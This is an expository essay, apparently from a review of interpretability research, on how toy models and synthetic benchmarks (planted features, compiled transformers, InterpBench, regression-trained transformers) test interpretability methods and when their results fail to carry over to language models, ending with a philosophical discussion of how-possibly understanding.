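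Passing a test on a toy model is weak evidence that a method works on language models, because a method can work on an easy case and fail on a hard one. Suppose that methods that work on language models pass an easy test 99 per cent of the time, and methods that fail on them pass it 80 per cent of the time. If a researcher starts out thinking that a method is equally likely to work or fail, a pass raises the probability that it works from 50 to only 55 per cent, whereas a failure lowers it to 5 per cent. A pass is strong evidence only if the toy model contains the difficulties that make bad methods fail on language models.

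Failure can mislead too. If the toy model has some peculiarity that language models lack, a good method may fail because of it.

### Planted features

The simplest test of a sparse autoencoder uses artificial activations instead of ones from a network. Researchers choose a list of feature directions, add up a few at random to make each activation, and train the autoencoder on the results without giving it the list. An early example is *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture. Its data had twice as many features as dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

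The report measured recovery by finding the most similar learned direction dⱼ for each planted feature fᵢ and averaging the similarities over all n features:

(1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

A score of 1 means every planted feature has an exact match. With a suitable sparsity penalty, the autoencoders recovered almost all the features. This surprised the researchers, who had thought an autoencoder might reconstruct the data well without finding the directions that generated them. *Replication: Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* later reproduced the result.

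Nobody can calculate this score for a language model, so Conjecture also looked for signs of success that don't require the true list. It checked whether some learned directions were never active, which happened in the toy data when the autoencoder had too many directions or too strong a penalty, and whether autoencoders of different sizes learned the same directions. These checks identified good settings in the toy data. In a small six-layer language model, however, even the largest autoencoders had no directions that were never active, and autoencoders of different sizes often learned different directions.

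The lack of unused directions led the researchers to suggest very tentatively that a model with 256 dimensions stored more than 100,000 features. Lee Sharkey, one of the researchers, later regretted giving a figure because many readers took it too seriously. A follow-up, *A Small Update to the Sparse Coding Interim Research Report* (2023), used a language model with a 16-dimensional residual stream and found much closer agreement with the toy data. It attributed the earlier mismatch to autoencoders that had not been trained for long enough. If so, the assumptions about features were not the main problem, but results from one very small model are not enough to confirm this.

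Readers raised several objections to those assumptions. Two features per dimension is a very favourable ratio, and one of the researchers agreed that real networks probably have much stronger interference. The report did not compare its data with the measured distribution of MLP activations. All its features had the same scale and random directions, whereas a network learns its feature directions. One reader proposed training a network to compute in superposition and then trying to recover the features it used. These objections weaken the evidence from the autoencoder's success, because the test may have left out difficulties found in real networks, but they would have mattered much less if the autoencoder had failed.

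Another reader later found a failure in an even simpler case. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature, whose true value is 2, and its loss is the squared error plus λ times its estimate x. The loss (2 − x)² + λx is lowest at x = 2 − λ/2, which is 1.5 when λ is 1, so the penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate the feature. This result does carry over to larger autoencoders with the same penalty, because its cause does not depend on their size. Sharkey reported that researchers had seen such underestimates in practice.

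### Harder synthetic data

Later researchers used harder test data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* criticises the usual ratio of about two features per dimension and uses 32 per dimension instead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use about 21 and also arrange many features in hierarchies, where a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if a general one such as "dog" is. Some papers still use the low ratio, including *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

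Difficulty depends on the number of active features as well as the ratio. If k features of strength 1 are active in m dimensions and their directions are random, the typical interference on an inactive feature is about √(k/m), regardless of the total number of features.

| Data | Features | Dimensions m | Active at once, k | Typical interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* | 100 | 50 | 5 | 0.32 |
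| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 0.21 |

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four types of autoencoder, each with exactly as many directions as there were features. When all features were equally common, the TopK type, which keeps the k largest entries for each input, recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three types explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost no features. For example, BatchTopK, which keeps the largest entries across a batch of inputs, found 3 of the 3,200. TopK's success shows that the task was possible, so missing information does not explain why the others failed. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other types 7 to 9 per cent, mostly the most common features.

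Chanin and Garriga-Alonso got better results with autoencoders that had only 4,096 directions for 16,384 planted features. They measured how well each learned direction detected its closest planted feature, using the F1 score, which is 1 when there are no missed detections or false alarms. The best type, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. It trains nested sets of directions, each of which has to reconstruct the activations by itself. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974, so most of the information could be extracted with a linear method.

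Matryoshka autoencoders did best in one study and recovered few features in the other, partly because the studies measured different things. An autoencoder can get a high F1 score by representing common features accurately, yet miss most of the full list. The hierarchies might also favour Matryoshka's nested design, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that it kept its lead when they varied the hierarchies' depth. Interference, which was about twice as strong in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, is another possible cause. The ranking of methods can therefore depend on choices about the data, and researchers can't yet check those choices against a language model.

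### Agreement with rankings on language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their benchmark results transfer to language models because the same broad patterns appear there. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstruct activations relatively poorly but detect features well. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose directions one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, show the opposite pattern. BatchTopK autoencoders perform about as well as JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn their activation thresholds. The agreement is encouraging but qualitative, and researchers had reported these patterns in language models before the benchmark existed.

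When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased superposition in the synthetic data, Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations better but matched the planted features less well, apparently because it had learned to exploit the overlaps between features. Researchers could not have tested this explanation on a language model.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, then used the same synthetic data to check the tests that produce the rankings on language models. These tests come from SAEBench, the standard collection for evaluating autoencoders. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on the synthetic data, measured how closely their directions matched the planted ones, and compared this with their scores on synthetic versions of three tests:

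- Sparse probing predicts a property of the input from a few of the autoencoder's entries.
- Targeted probe perturbation removes the directions linked to one category and checks whether this damages only the classifier for that category.
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a biased classifier, for instance one trained on examples in which all doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears after removing the directions linked to the misleading property.

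| Test | Entries used or removed | Rank correlation with match to planted features |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 16 | +0.82 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 500 | +0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | +0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 |

Chanin also built a perfect autoencoder from the planted features themselves. Spurious correlation removal, at its standard setting of 10, clearly failed this test, scoring the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Sparse probing did better but could not separate good autoencoders from very good ones. On single features, nearly all of them scored above 0.99, although their match to the planted directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

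This argument is partly circular, because agreement with language-model benchmarks was a reason to trust the synthetic data, which then became a reason to distrust some of those benchmarks. The verdict also depends on the version of the synthetic model, since the correlation for spurious correlation removal at its standard setting varied from +0.90 to −0.10 across versions. But Chanin has separate evidence from Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. When the tests removed 500 directions, the scores for both targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal fell as training continued. If those scores were valid, they would mean that training makes autoencoders worse.

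Rankings of autoencoders trained on language models vary with the measure used, so there is no simple answer to whether synthetic rankings match them. The average rank correlation between SAEBench's more informative measures was 0.44 for four very different autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B, and 0.08 for four similar ones. Synthetic data can reproduce large differences between types of autoencoder, but for similar autoencoders there is no reliable language-model ranking to compare with the synthetic one.

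### Transformers compiled from programs

Planted features test whether a method finds the right directions, but not whether it finds the right algorithm. To test that, researchers can use the compiled transformers that Lindner and colleagues introduced, and check the method's answer against the source program. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to reconstruct programs from compiled weights. It reproduced more than 30 per cent of the test programs exactly, and more than 70 per cent of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals.

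Thurnherr and Riesen point out that compiled weights have a simple form, which limits what their success implies about trained networks. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) lists the main differences between compiled and trained transformers: in a compiled transformer, most weights and activations are zero, no features are in superposition, and the task uses only a small part of the activations. A method could succeed on compiled transformers by exploiting any of these properties.

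Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions, training a single matrix while keeping the compiled weights fixed. The program that computes the fraction of tokens equal to x needed only 6 of its 14 dimensions to perform as well as before. The compression mostly kept the important variables in separate dimensions and discarded the inputs for letters other than x, which the task doesn't require.

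Compressing the networks made it less certain what they were computing. One program sorts a list by counting, for each number, how many others are smaller, and using that count as the number's new position. After compression, the network still sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones was only about 0.8. The compiled network had a separate dimension for each possible position, whereas the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single number. The source program no longer described the network exactly. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

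### Transformers trained to contain a circuit

Gupta and colleagues wanted networks with natural-looking weights and a known circuit, so they trained transformers to follow a given program internally. They started from an existing method based on interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. It assigns each step of the program to a part of the transformer, replaces the values of a step and its matching part with their values on another input, and trains the transformer to match the program's resulting output.

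This method can leave parts outside the intended circuit affecting the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the network adds the outputs of three parts, which compute 3x, x + 2 and −x. Only the part that computes 3x is supposed to belong to the circuit. For x = 1, the network correctly outputs 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. Replacing 3x with its value for x = 5 gives 15 + 3 − 1 = 17, as in the program. But making the same replacement in x + 2 gives 3 + 7 − 1 = 9 instead of 5, so that part also affects the output. Gupta and colleagues prevented this by also intervening on parts outside the circuit during training and penalising any change in the output.

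InterpBench provides 86 small transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. In the case it plots, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained transformer. The paper also tests five automatic methods for finding circuits on 16 of the networks.

ACDC, which intervenes on connections to find out which ones matter, performed best. It clearly outperformed subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), which learns which parts of a network can be switched off. Earlier comparisons relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, and had not shown a clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of connections from gradients, did poorly. A refined version did about as well as ACDC, with no statistically significant difference between them. Gupta and colleagues conclude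 that these two are equally good on these tasks, but 16 networks may be too few to detect a modest difference.

Gupta and colleagues found that their networks had very small gradients, which may partly explain why the gradient-based methods failed. The gradients may be small because the networks were trained until they passed every intervention test. If ordinary networks have larger gradients, these methods might work better on them. The premise that whatever works on a language model also works on the toy model would then be false for these methods.

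Each network also performs only one small task and has too few features to test sparse autoencoders. Success on these networks therefore does not show whether a method can find one circuit among the many in a language model.

### Several circuits that pass the same test

A benchmark network has a correct answer because its designers made sure that only one circuit affects the output. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. *Which Circuit is it?*, a series of LessWrong posts, studies this problem in toy networks, some small enough that researchers can list and modify every possible subcircuit.

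A network with three neurons is enough to show the difficulty. Its inputs a and b are each 0 or 1, and it has to answer yes only if both are 1. The neurons are h₁ = ReLU(a + b − 1), h₂ = ReLU(a) and h₃ = ReLU(a − b). The output is h₁ + h₂ − h₃, and anything above 0.5 counts as yes. The table gives the output for each input when some of the neurons are set to zero.

| Neurons kept | a = 0, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 0 | a = 1, b = 1 | All answers correct? |
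|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| h₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| h₃ | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | no |
| h₁, h₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | no |
| h₁, h₃ | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | yes |
| h₂, h₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | yes |

Four of the seven subcircuits give the correct output for every input. Two of them, h₁ alone and h₂ with h₃, share no neurons and use different methods. The first checks whether the inputs add up to more than 1, while the second starts with a and subtracts the case in which b is missing. A researcher who tested only one of them could reasonably but wrongly report it as the circuit for the task.

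Choosing the smallest sufficient circuit would favour h₁, but that choice reflects a preference for short explanations, not evidence about how the network works. The only necessary neuron is h₃, which is not in that circuit. Removing h₃ from the full network causes an error, whereas removing h₁ or h₂ leaves every answer correct.

Stricter tests can rule out some of these claims. If both inputs are 1 and h₁ is given the value it would have if both were 0, the output falls from 2 to 1, but the answer is still yes. The answer therefore does not depend on h₁ alone, because the network has two routes to it and either is sufficient. If researchers require the exact output and not just the right answer, only the complete network passes.

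Anyone who claims to have found a circuit therefore needs to specify which outputs have to match and what replaces the removed parts. The choice of replacement matters even in networks designed to have one circuit. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their averages, only parts inside the circuit affected the output, but when they used zeros, parts outside it did too. A likely reason is that some outside parts add a constant, which averaging preserves and zeroing removes.

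To claim that a circuit is the only one, researchers would also have to rule out the alternatives. This is easy with three neurons, but a network with 144 attention heads has about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets of heads, so automatic methods have to search selectively. Benchmarks such as InterpBench do not test whether these methods detect a second circuit, because the benchmark networks are trained with a penalty on any route outside the intended circuit. A method could therefore get a perfect score and still miss a second circuit in a network that has redundant ones.

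## Toy results that did not hold in larger networks

Several claims based on simplified networks have failed later tests, some in language models and others in the toy networks themselves. The most prominent claim is about in-context learning.

### Gradient descent inside a small transformer

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed that a transformer learns from examples in its prompt by running gradient descent within its activations. In their account, the attention layers fit a small implicit model to the examples and apply it to the new question.

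Their toy task is linear regression. Each training sequence contains N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ = Wxᵢ and W is a new random matrix for every sequence. The network then receives one more input, x\*, and has to predict the corresponding output. If the implicit model starts at W = 0, one step of gradient descent on the squared error over the N pairs changes it to (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ, where η is the step size. The prediction is therefore

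ŷ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x\*).

An attention head without the softmax computes the same sum if its keys are the xᵢ, its query is x\* and its values are the yᵢ. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the new input is 3. The dot products of the keys with the query are 3 and 6, so the sum is 2·3 + 4·6 = 30. Multiplying by η/N, with η = 0.4 and N = 2, gives the correct prediction of 6. A softmax head would take a weighted average of the values 2 and 4, so it could not reach 6 without later rescaling.

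Training produced this solution. After a simple rescaling, the weights of a trained one-layer network closely matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. When inputs were larger than those in training, the network's loss also rose in the same way as gradient descent's. Deeper networks did better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer, but they closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. The match was worse with softmax attention and the other standard transformer components.

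This is strong evidence about small networks trained on regression. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesised that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms, but expected their findings to explain only a limited part of the process.

### Tests on pretrained language models

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) pointed out that a transformer's ability to carry out gradient descent does not imply that pretrained language models do so. The toy network is trained directly on in-context learning, because every training sequence is a regression problem like those in the test and the loss depends only on the final answer. A language model is trained to predict the next token of ordinary text, and its ability to learn from examples emerges from that training.

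They also compared the constructed weights with those of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. At that size, more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, whereas the real matrices are much less sparse. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis because, as von Oswald and colleagues had noted, only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction. Rotating the keys and queries together fills in the zeros without changing any attention score.

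Changing the order of the examples is a better test. Gradient descent on the average loss over all the examples gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA-7B's predictions changed when Shen and colleagues rearranged eight examples in its prompt. They changed more than the predictions of models fine-tuned (trained further) on the same examples with two common versions of gradient descent that depend on order. This rules out an exact equivalence with ordinary gradient descent, but not an approximate one.

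Shen and colleagues then compared prompting with fine-tuning on four text-classification tasks. Fine-tuning on 8 examples gave accuracies between 36 and 49 per cent. Fine-tuning on 512 examples gave between 65 and 75 per cent, about what prompting achieved with far fewer examples. The model's ten most probable next tokens overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two orderings of the same prompt. However, most pairs of fine-tuned models that differed in step size and training time also had little overlap, so low overlap alone does not show that prompting uses a different algorithm from fine-tuning.

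Fine-tuning the whole model is also a poor test of the toy result, which concerns a small implicit model inside the network. Nobody knows where such a model would be in LLaMA-7B, and testing every subset of weights is infeasible. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned only the value matrix of one deep layer and of one middle layer, and neither update had the same effect as prompting. They concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis. The toy result has therefore not carried over to language models, but these tests do not rule out every version of it.

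### The missing baseline

Dai and colleagues reported in 2023 that prompting and fine-tuning change a real language model's activations in similar ways, which seemed to support the hypothesis outside regression tasks. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with models of 1.3 billion parameters and added a control model with random weights, which cannot learn from examples.

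The main measure was the cosine similarity between the two procedures' changes to the attention layers' outputs. Across five tasks, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.17 in the trained model and from 0.04 to 0.18 in the untrained one. The similarity Dai and colleagues found therefore need not come from anything the model learned. A second measure, based on attention scores, fit their claim better, since on one sentiment task the trained model scored 0.31 and the untrained one 0.05.

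The original version of the main measure also had a mathematical flaw. It could be positive for unrelated changes because it rescaled the outputs to length one before subtracting z, the output without examples. Suppose that prompting and fine-tuning add unrelated random vectors r and r′ to z, each with a squared length three times that of z. Both outputs are then twice as long as z, and the rescaled changes point in the directions r − z and r′ − z. These share the component −z, so their cosine similarity is about 1/4.

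Deutch and colleagues also noted that during prompting, the change in a layer depends only on earlier layers, whereas in fine-tuning the gradient also depends on later ones. They designed a version of gradient descent that updates each layer without using later layers. This raised the average similarity of attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. They stressed that this evidence counts against the claim about fine-tuning the language model itself, and that the regression studies make a different claim.

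### Replies and later versions

In a follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) accepted that the regression set-up had "forced" in-context learning, so they trained transformers to predict the next element of a sequence, as language models do. The sequences came from artificial dynamical systems, in which a hidden rule turns each state into the next.

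They again found gradient-based learning, now spread over several layers. Their theory requires each position to hold both the current and the previous element, but the network receives them separately. After training, a linear classifier could recover the previous element from the first layer's output, as the theory predicted.

The toy network in this reply learns by next-token prediction, as language models do, but its training data still differ from theirs. To predict such a sequence well, the network must estimate a numerical rule from the elements so far. Ordinary text seldom has this form, so the training data may matter as much as the training objective.

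There is some evidence from language models that success on a practised task is a poor guide to how a model handles tasks it never practised. *From Copying to Composition* describes further training on synthetic documents that define a small system of word endings, show some combinations and leave the model to work out others. The models soon stopped favouring copied answers and began to combine the endings. But in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the improvement was limited to tasks of the form they had practised.

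Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, defended a more general connection between prompts and weight changes. Let a be the output of an attention layer without the examples, δ the change that the examples cause, and W the first weight matrix of the MLP that follows. The MLP receives W(a + δ), and it would receive exactly the same numbers without the examples if W changed by

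ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

In one dimension, suppose W is 2 and the attention output is 1 without the examples and 3 with them. The product of W and the attention output is then 6 with the examples, and the network would get the same product without them if W were 6.

This identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including random ones, so it cannot show that language models have learned to perform gradient descent. Dherin and colleagues also write the successive changes, one per prompt token, as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that one can do this with any sequence of added matrices by choosing a suitable linear loss for each step. They recover a step on the usual least-squares loss only for linear attention with specially chosen weights, much as in the original construction. They also report that in networks with softmax attention, the implicit changes resemble those of fine-tuning,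 but those experiments again used linear functions.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, applied the comparison to prompts that give each example a score. They constructed attention weights that imitate policy gradient, a method that adjusts a model to favour high-reward outputs. The correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions. In several language models, high-scoring examples received more attention and had more influence on the output. This agrees with the hypothesis, but almost any mechanism that uses the scores would have the same effect.

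Regression remains the standard setting for this theory. *Context Collapse* (2026) still presents gradient descent as an explanation of in-context learning, citing networks trained on regression. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) analyzes only regression with Gaussian inputs and leaves the effect of natural language to future work.

### Compressed computation

A toy result can also be wrong about the toy network itself. In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, and they called this compressed computation. It looked like another case of computation in superposition, which Elhage and colleagues had reported in networks trained to compute absolute values.

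The network receives 100 inputs, most of them zero at any time, and for each input xᵢ it must output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). A residual connection carries the inputs past the neurons, so the neurons only need to supply ReLU(xᵢ). The obvious solution is to use one neuron for each of 50 inputs and ignore the rest. Active inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so the average square of ReLU(xᵢ) is 1/6. Ignoring half of the inputs therefore gives a mean squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083, per active input. The trained network's error was about 0.06, and it treated all 100 inputs similarly.

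*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) traced the advantage to the residual connection. The network stores the inputs along fixed random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions and reads them out along the same directions. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, the inputs interfere slightly with one another. If the rows of a matrix E are the directions, the residual connection delivers EEᵀx instead of x, and the neurons have to supply

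ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − EEᵀ

and I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The extra term Mx is an accident of the design.

The additional task probably lowers the loss because mixing makes some directions of the target matrix smaller, so leaving them out adds less error. For a single positive input, the neurons have to output a column of I + M, and 50 neurons can reproduce at most 50 independent directions of this matrix. Without the mixing term M, all 100 directions are the same size, so dropping any 50 adds the same error. Mixing enlarges some directions and shrinks others. If two directions have sizes 1.25 and 0.75 instead of 1 and 1, dropping the smaller one adds an error of 0.75², or about 0.56, instead of 1. The network can therefore reduce its loss by concentrating on the larger directions, without computing more than 50 functions.

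The experimental results are consistent with this explanation. The learned neuron directions lay mostly in the subspace spanned by the eigenvectors of M with the 50 largest eigenvalues. As the mixing increased from zero, the loss fell almost linearly, then rose again when the mixing became large. This is expected because the benefit of mixing grows in proportion to the mixing at first, while the error it adds grows with the square of the mixing.

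Without any mixing, the trained network did no better than the obvious solution. Braun and colleagues had suspected that the residual connection merely helped training find a good solution. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* tested this by taking a network trained with mixing and continuing its training without it. The loss immediately rose to the level of the obvious solution or above. The paper therefore gives good reason to reject the original interpretation, although it does not fully explain how the network uses the mixing. The absolute-value networks have no such residual connection, so this criticism does not apply to them.

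A later change to the loss partly reversed that conclusion. A version of the network without the residual connection, trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square, computes all 100 functions about equally well. It represents each input by a combination of five to seven neurons, and different inputs share neurons. Squared error does little to encourage this sharing. One error of 1 and four errors of 1/2 have the same total square, but their total fourth powers are 1 and 1/4, so the fourth power favours many small errors over a few large ones.

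This makes it more plausible that training can produce computation in superposition, but not that it does so in language models. Language models are usually trained to minimize the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, which is neither of these powers. The task may matter too. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, studied small networks that have to compute the logical AND of every pair of inputs, so 100 inputs would require 4,950 outputs. Theorists had already designed circuits for computing in superposition, but few researchers had investigated whether training finds them.

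### Simplified copies of a trained network

Researchers also simplify trained networks, for example by keeping only the directions in which the activations vary most. The simplified copy is easier to interpret, and it might be more reliable than an independent toy model because it comes from the target network itself. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such copies still match the original on new kinds of input.

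Their main example is a two-layer transformer that completes sequences of brackets. Each closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open, so the only closing bracket allowed after "{ [" is "]". The training sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. The trained network was almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75 per cent accurate on deeper nesting. Its first attention layer seems to calculate the nesting depth at each position, and its second seems to use the depth to find the matching bracket.

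Friedman and colleagues simplified the second attention layer by projecting its keys and queries onto a few directions, replacing them with cluster centres, or making each position attend only to its highest-scoring key. In a second experiment, they trained four-layer transformers on Java functions and simplified one attention head at a time. They used functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go as the new data.

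| Simplified copy | Agreement on familiar data | Result on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets: keys and queries reduced from 32 to 4 dimensions | Nearly 100% | Considerably lower agreement on new arrangements, which the original handled almost perfectly |
| Brackets: attention only to the highest-scoring key | High | Still high on new arrangements; slightly more accurate than the original on deeper nesting |
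| Code: one head reduced from 64 to 16 dimensions, predicting repeated words | 75% | As low as 61% |

The bracket copies failed because the directions they retained captured only coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, and did not separate depths precisely enough. A copy with eight dimensions failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly.

This can happen whenever researchers choose directions by how active they are in a sample. A feature with strength 1 in one per cent of the sample, and absent elsewhere, has a mean square of 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a feature present at the same strength in half the sample. The procedure will tend to discard the rare feature, even if it is always present in the new data. Adding new kinds of input to the sample might help, but a network can also represent an important feature weakly for other reasons,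 such as because it is hard to compute.

The figures for code are not typical, because they come from the most sensitive attention head, which appears to be an induction head. Agreement of 75 per cent on familiar data would already have been a reason for caution. The average gap across heads was statistically significant but small for spaces and keywords, and there was no clear gap for more deeply nested Java functions. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the problem is worst in tasks that depend on using one feature precisely, such as copying a name or closing a bracket. They studied only small networks and simplified one component at a time, so they did not establish how large the gaps are in language models.

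### Causes of failure and checks

The three cases call for different checks.

| Cause | Case | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Different training | In-context learning as gradient descent | Give regression prompts to a network that has never trained on regression, and look for the same algorithm |
| Artefact of the set-up | Compressed computation | Remove the mixing term, retrain, and compare the loss with the obvious solution |
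| Agreement only on the tested inputs | Simplified copies | Compare the copy with the original on kinds of input that played no part in making it |

Only the first of these checks requires a network trained like a language model. Researchers can run the other two on the small network, often with little effort, and it makes sense to do so before looking for the result in a large one.

The same causes appear in results on arithmetic and attention. GPT-2-XL lacked periodic number features when it was trained only on addition, so the difference in training mattered there. How important induction heads seemed depended on how researchers measured in-context learning, which is similar to the problem of results that agree only on the tested inputs.

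A claim can fail to hold in larger networks for more than one reason. The regression networks were trained differently from language models, but Dai and colleagues' experiment also appeared to support the claim partly because its measure was flawed. A control with random weights would have exposed the flaw.

Testing on new inputs is the hardest check to complete because researchers have to choose which inputs to try. Modular addition avoids this problem because researchers can test every possible input. In the bracket task, the copy that attended only to the highest-scoring key passed the test on new arrangements and differed from the original only when the nesting was deeper than in training, so a researcher who tried only new arrangements would have accepted it.

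## Whether toy models explain networks or tell researchers what to look for

A result from a toy model that does not hold in language models may still be useful if it leads researchers to measure something worthwhile. Whether that counts as a success depends on what toy models are for. They could be meant to help scientists understand the systems they simplify, or to guide research by suggesting what to measure, which concepts to use and which results would be surprising.

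### Understanding how something happens and how it could happen

Reutlinger and colleagues defend the first answer. In their account, a scientist understands a phenomenon through a model if the model explains the phenomenon and the scientist grasps the model. They leave it to cognitive scientists to work out what grasping is. One sign of it, which they take from Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, is the ability to see roughly what follows from a model without calculating. For example, someone who has grasped the superposition model can see that a network will probably store more features if the features become rarer.

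Simplicity matters for understanding because people can't grasp very complicated models. Reutlinger and colleagues compare Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation with a model of youth unemployment in Stockholm that simulates 87,924 people using real demographic data. The Stockholm model is more realistic, but they doubt that anyone can grasp it, so it provides little or no understanding in their sense.

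They distinguish two kinds of explanation. A how-actually explanation identifies the factors that produce a phenomenon, so its assumptions have to be at least approximately true. A how-possibly explanation identifies factors that could produce it. Every toy model contains false assumptions, so anyone who claims that one gives a how-actually explanation needs a reason to think those assumptions don't undermine the explanation.

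Embedded toy models can supply such a reason because they belong to a well-confirmed general theory. The Newtonian model of the earth's orbit, for example, leaves out the other planets, but physicists can use Newtonian mechanics to add them, calculate their effect, and show that the simple model is approximately true. The model therefore provides how-actually understanding. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that an embedded toy model does this only if the theory justifies its idealisations and that justification is compatible with the explanation being approximately true.

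Autonomous toy models do not belong to such a theory. In Schelling's model, for example, agents know the colour of all their neighbours and can move whenever they are dissatisfied, and income makes no difference. No general theory of cities specifies what would happen without these assumptions.

Philosophers have proposed two other ways to justify idealisations. Minimalists hold that an idealisation correctly indicates that the factor it leaves out is irrelevant. But Schelling's model leaves out income, which may well be relevant to segregation. Dispositionalists hold that a model correctly describes how a system would behave if nothing disturbed it. Applying such a model to a real city would require laws for combining the disturbances, and Schelling's model has no such laws. Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that the model provides only how-possibly understanding, meaning that it shows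 segregation can arise without strong racism, but not that it arose this way in Chicago. They do not claim that every autonomous model has this limitation.

They also think that how-possibly understanding is useful because it can answer questions about what is possible, help students learn, and lead to better models. Their example of a better model comes from econophysics, which applies statistical physics to economics. In one model of income, two people who meet pool all their money and divide it at random. If they have 30 and 10 and the first receives a quarter of the pool, they end up with 10 and 30. A later version lets people save part of their money. If each saves half, only 20 goes into the pool, and the same division leaves them with 20 each. The later version fits data on real incomes better.

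### Which kind the superposition model is

The superposition model is arguably embedded. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers know exactly how networks learn, because the rule that updates the weights plays the role of an equation of motion. The same kind of rule governs toy networks and language models, so a researcher can add layers or attention to a toy network and still know the equations that govern its training.

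The most important simplifications in the superposition model, however, concern the data. The update rule does not specify which features occur in text, how rare they are or which ones occur together, and Simon and colleagues concede that no one has so far found a simple way to characterise natural data. Researchers do not yet have a theory to guide them in replacing invented features with real ones, whereas physicists adding planets to a model can use Newtonian mechanics.

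Reutlinger and colleagues mention an in-between case that seems closer to the superposition model. The MIT bag model in physics represents a proton or similar particle as a hard sphere in which quarks move freely. Physicists have a well-confirmed theory of quarks, but at low energies they can solve it only with large computer simulations. They did not derive the bag model from this theory, but the model isolates one important part of it, the confinement of quarks, and a qualitative story connects the two. Likewise, nobody can solve the training equations of a language model by hand. The superposition model isolates one part of the problem, the shortage of dimensions, and a story about rare features in text connects it to language models. Reutlinger and colleagues leave open what kind of understanding such models provide.

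Minimalism can help justify idealisations such as the toy network's small size and its activation function, which seem to affect the pentagons and other shapes but not whether superposition occurs. It cannot justify assuming that features are sparse, because sparsity makes superposition worthwhile in the original model. For a how-actually explanation, features must also be sparse in language models, and token frequencies are only a rough guide to whether they are.

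For now, the superposition model therefore provides only how-possibly understanding of language models, meaning that it shows how they might work. It gives a fuller understanding of the small networks themselves, because researchers can watch superposition arise in them and explain why. Like Schelling's model, it also demonstrates a substantial possibility, since nobody designed the networks to use superposition.

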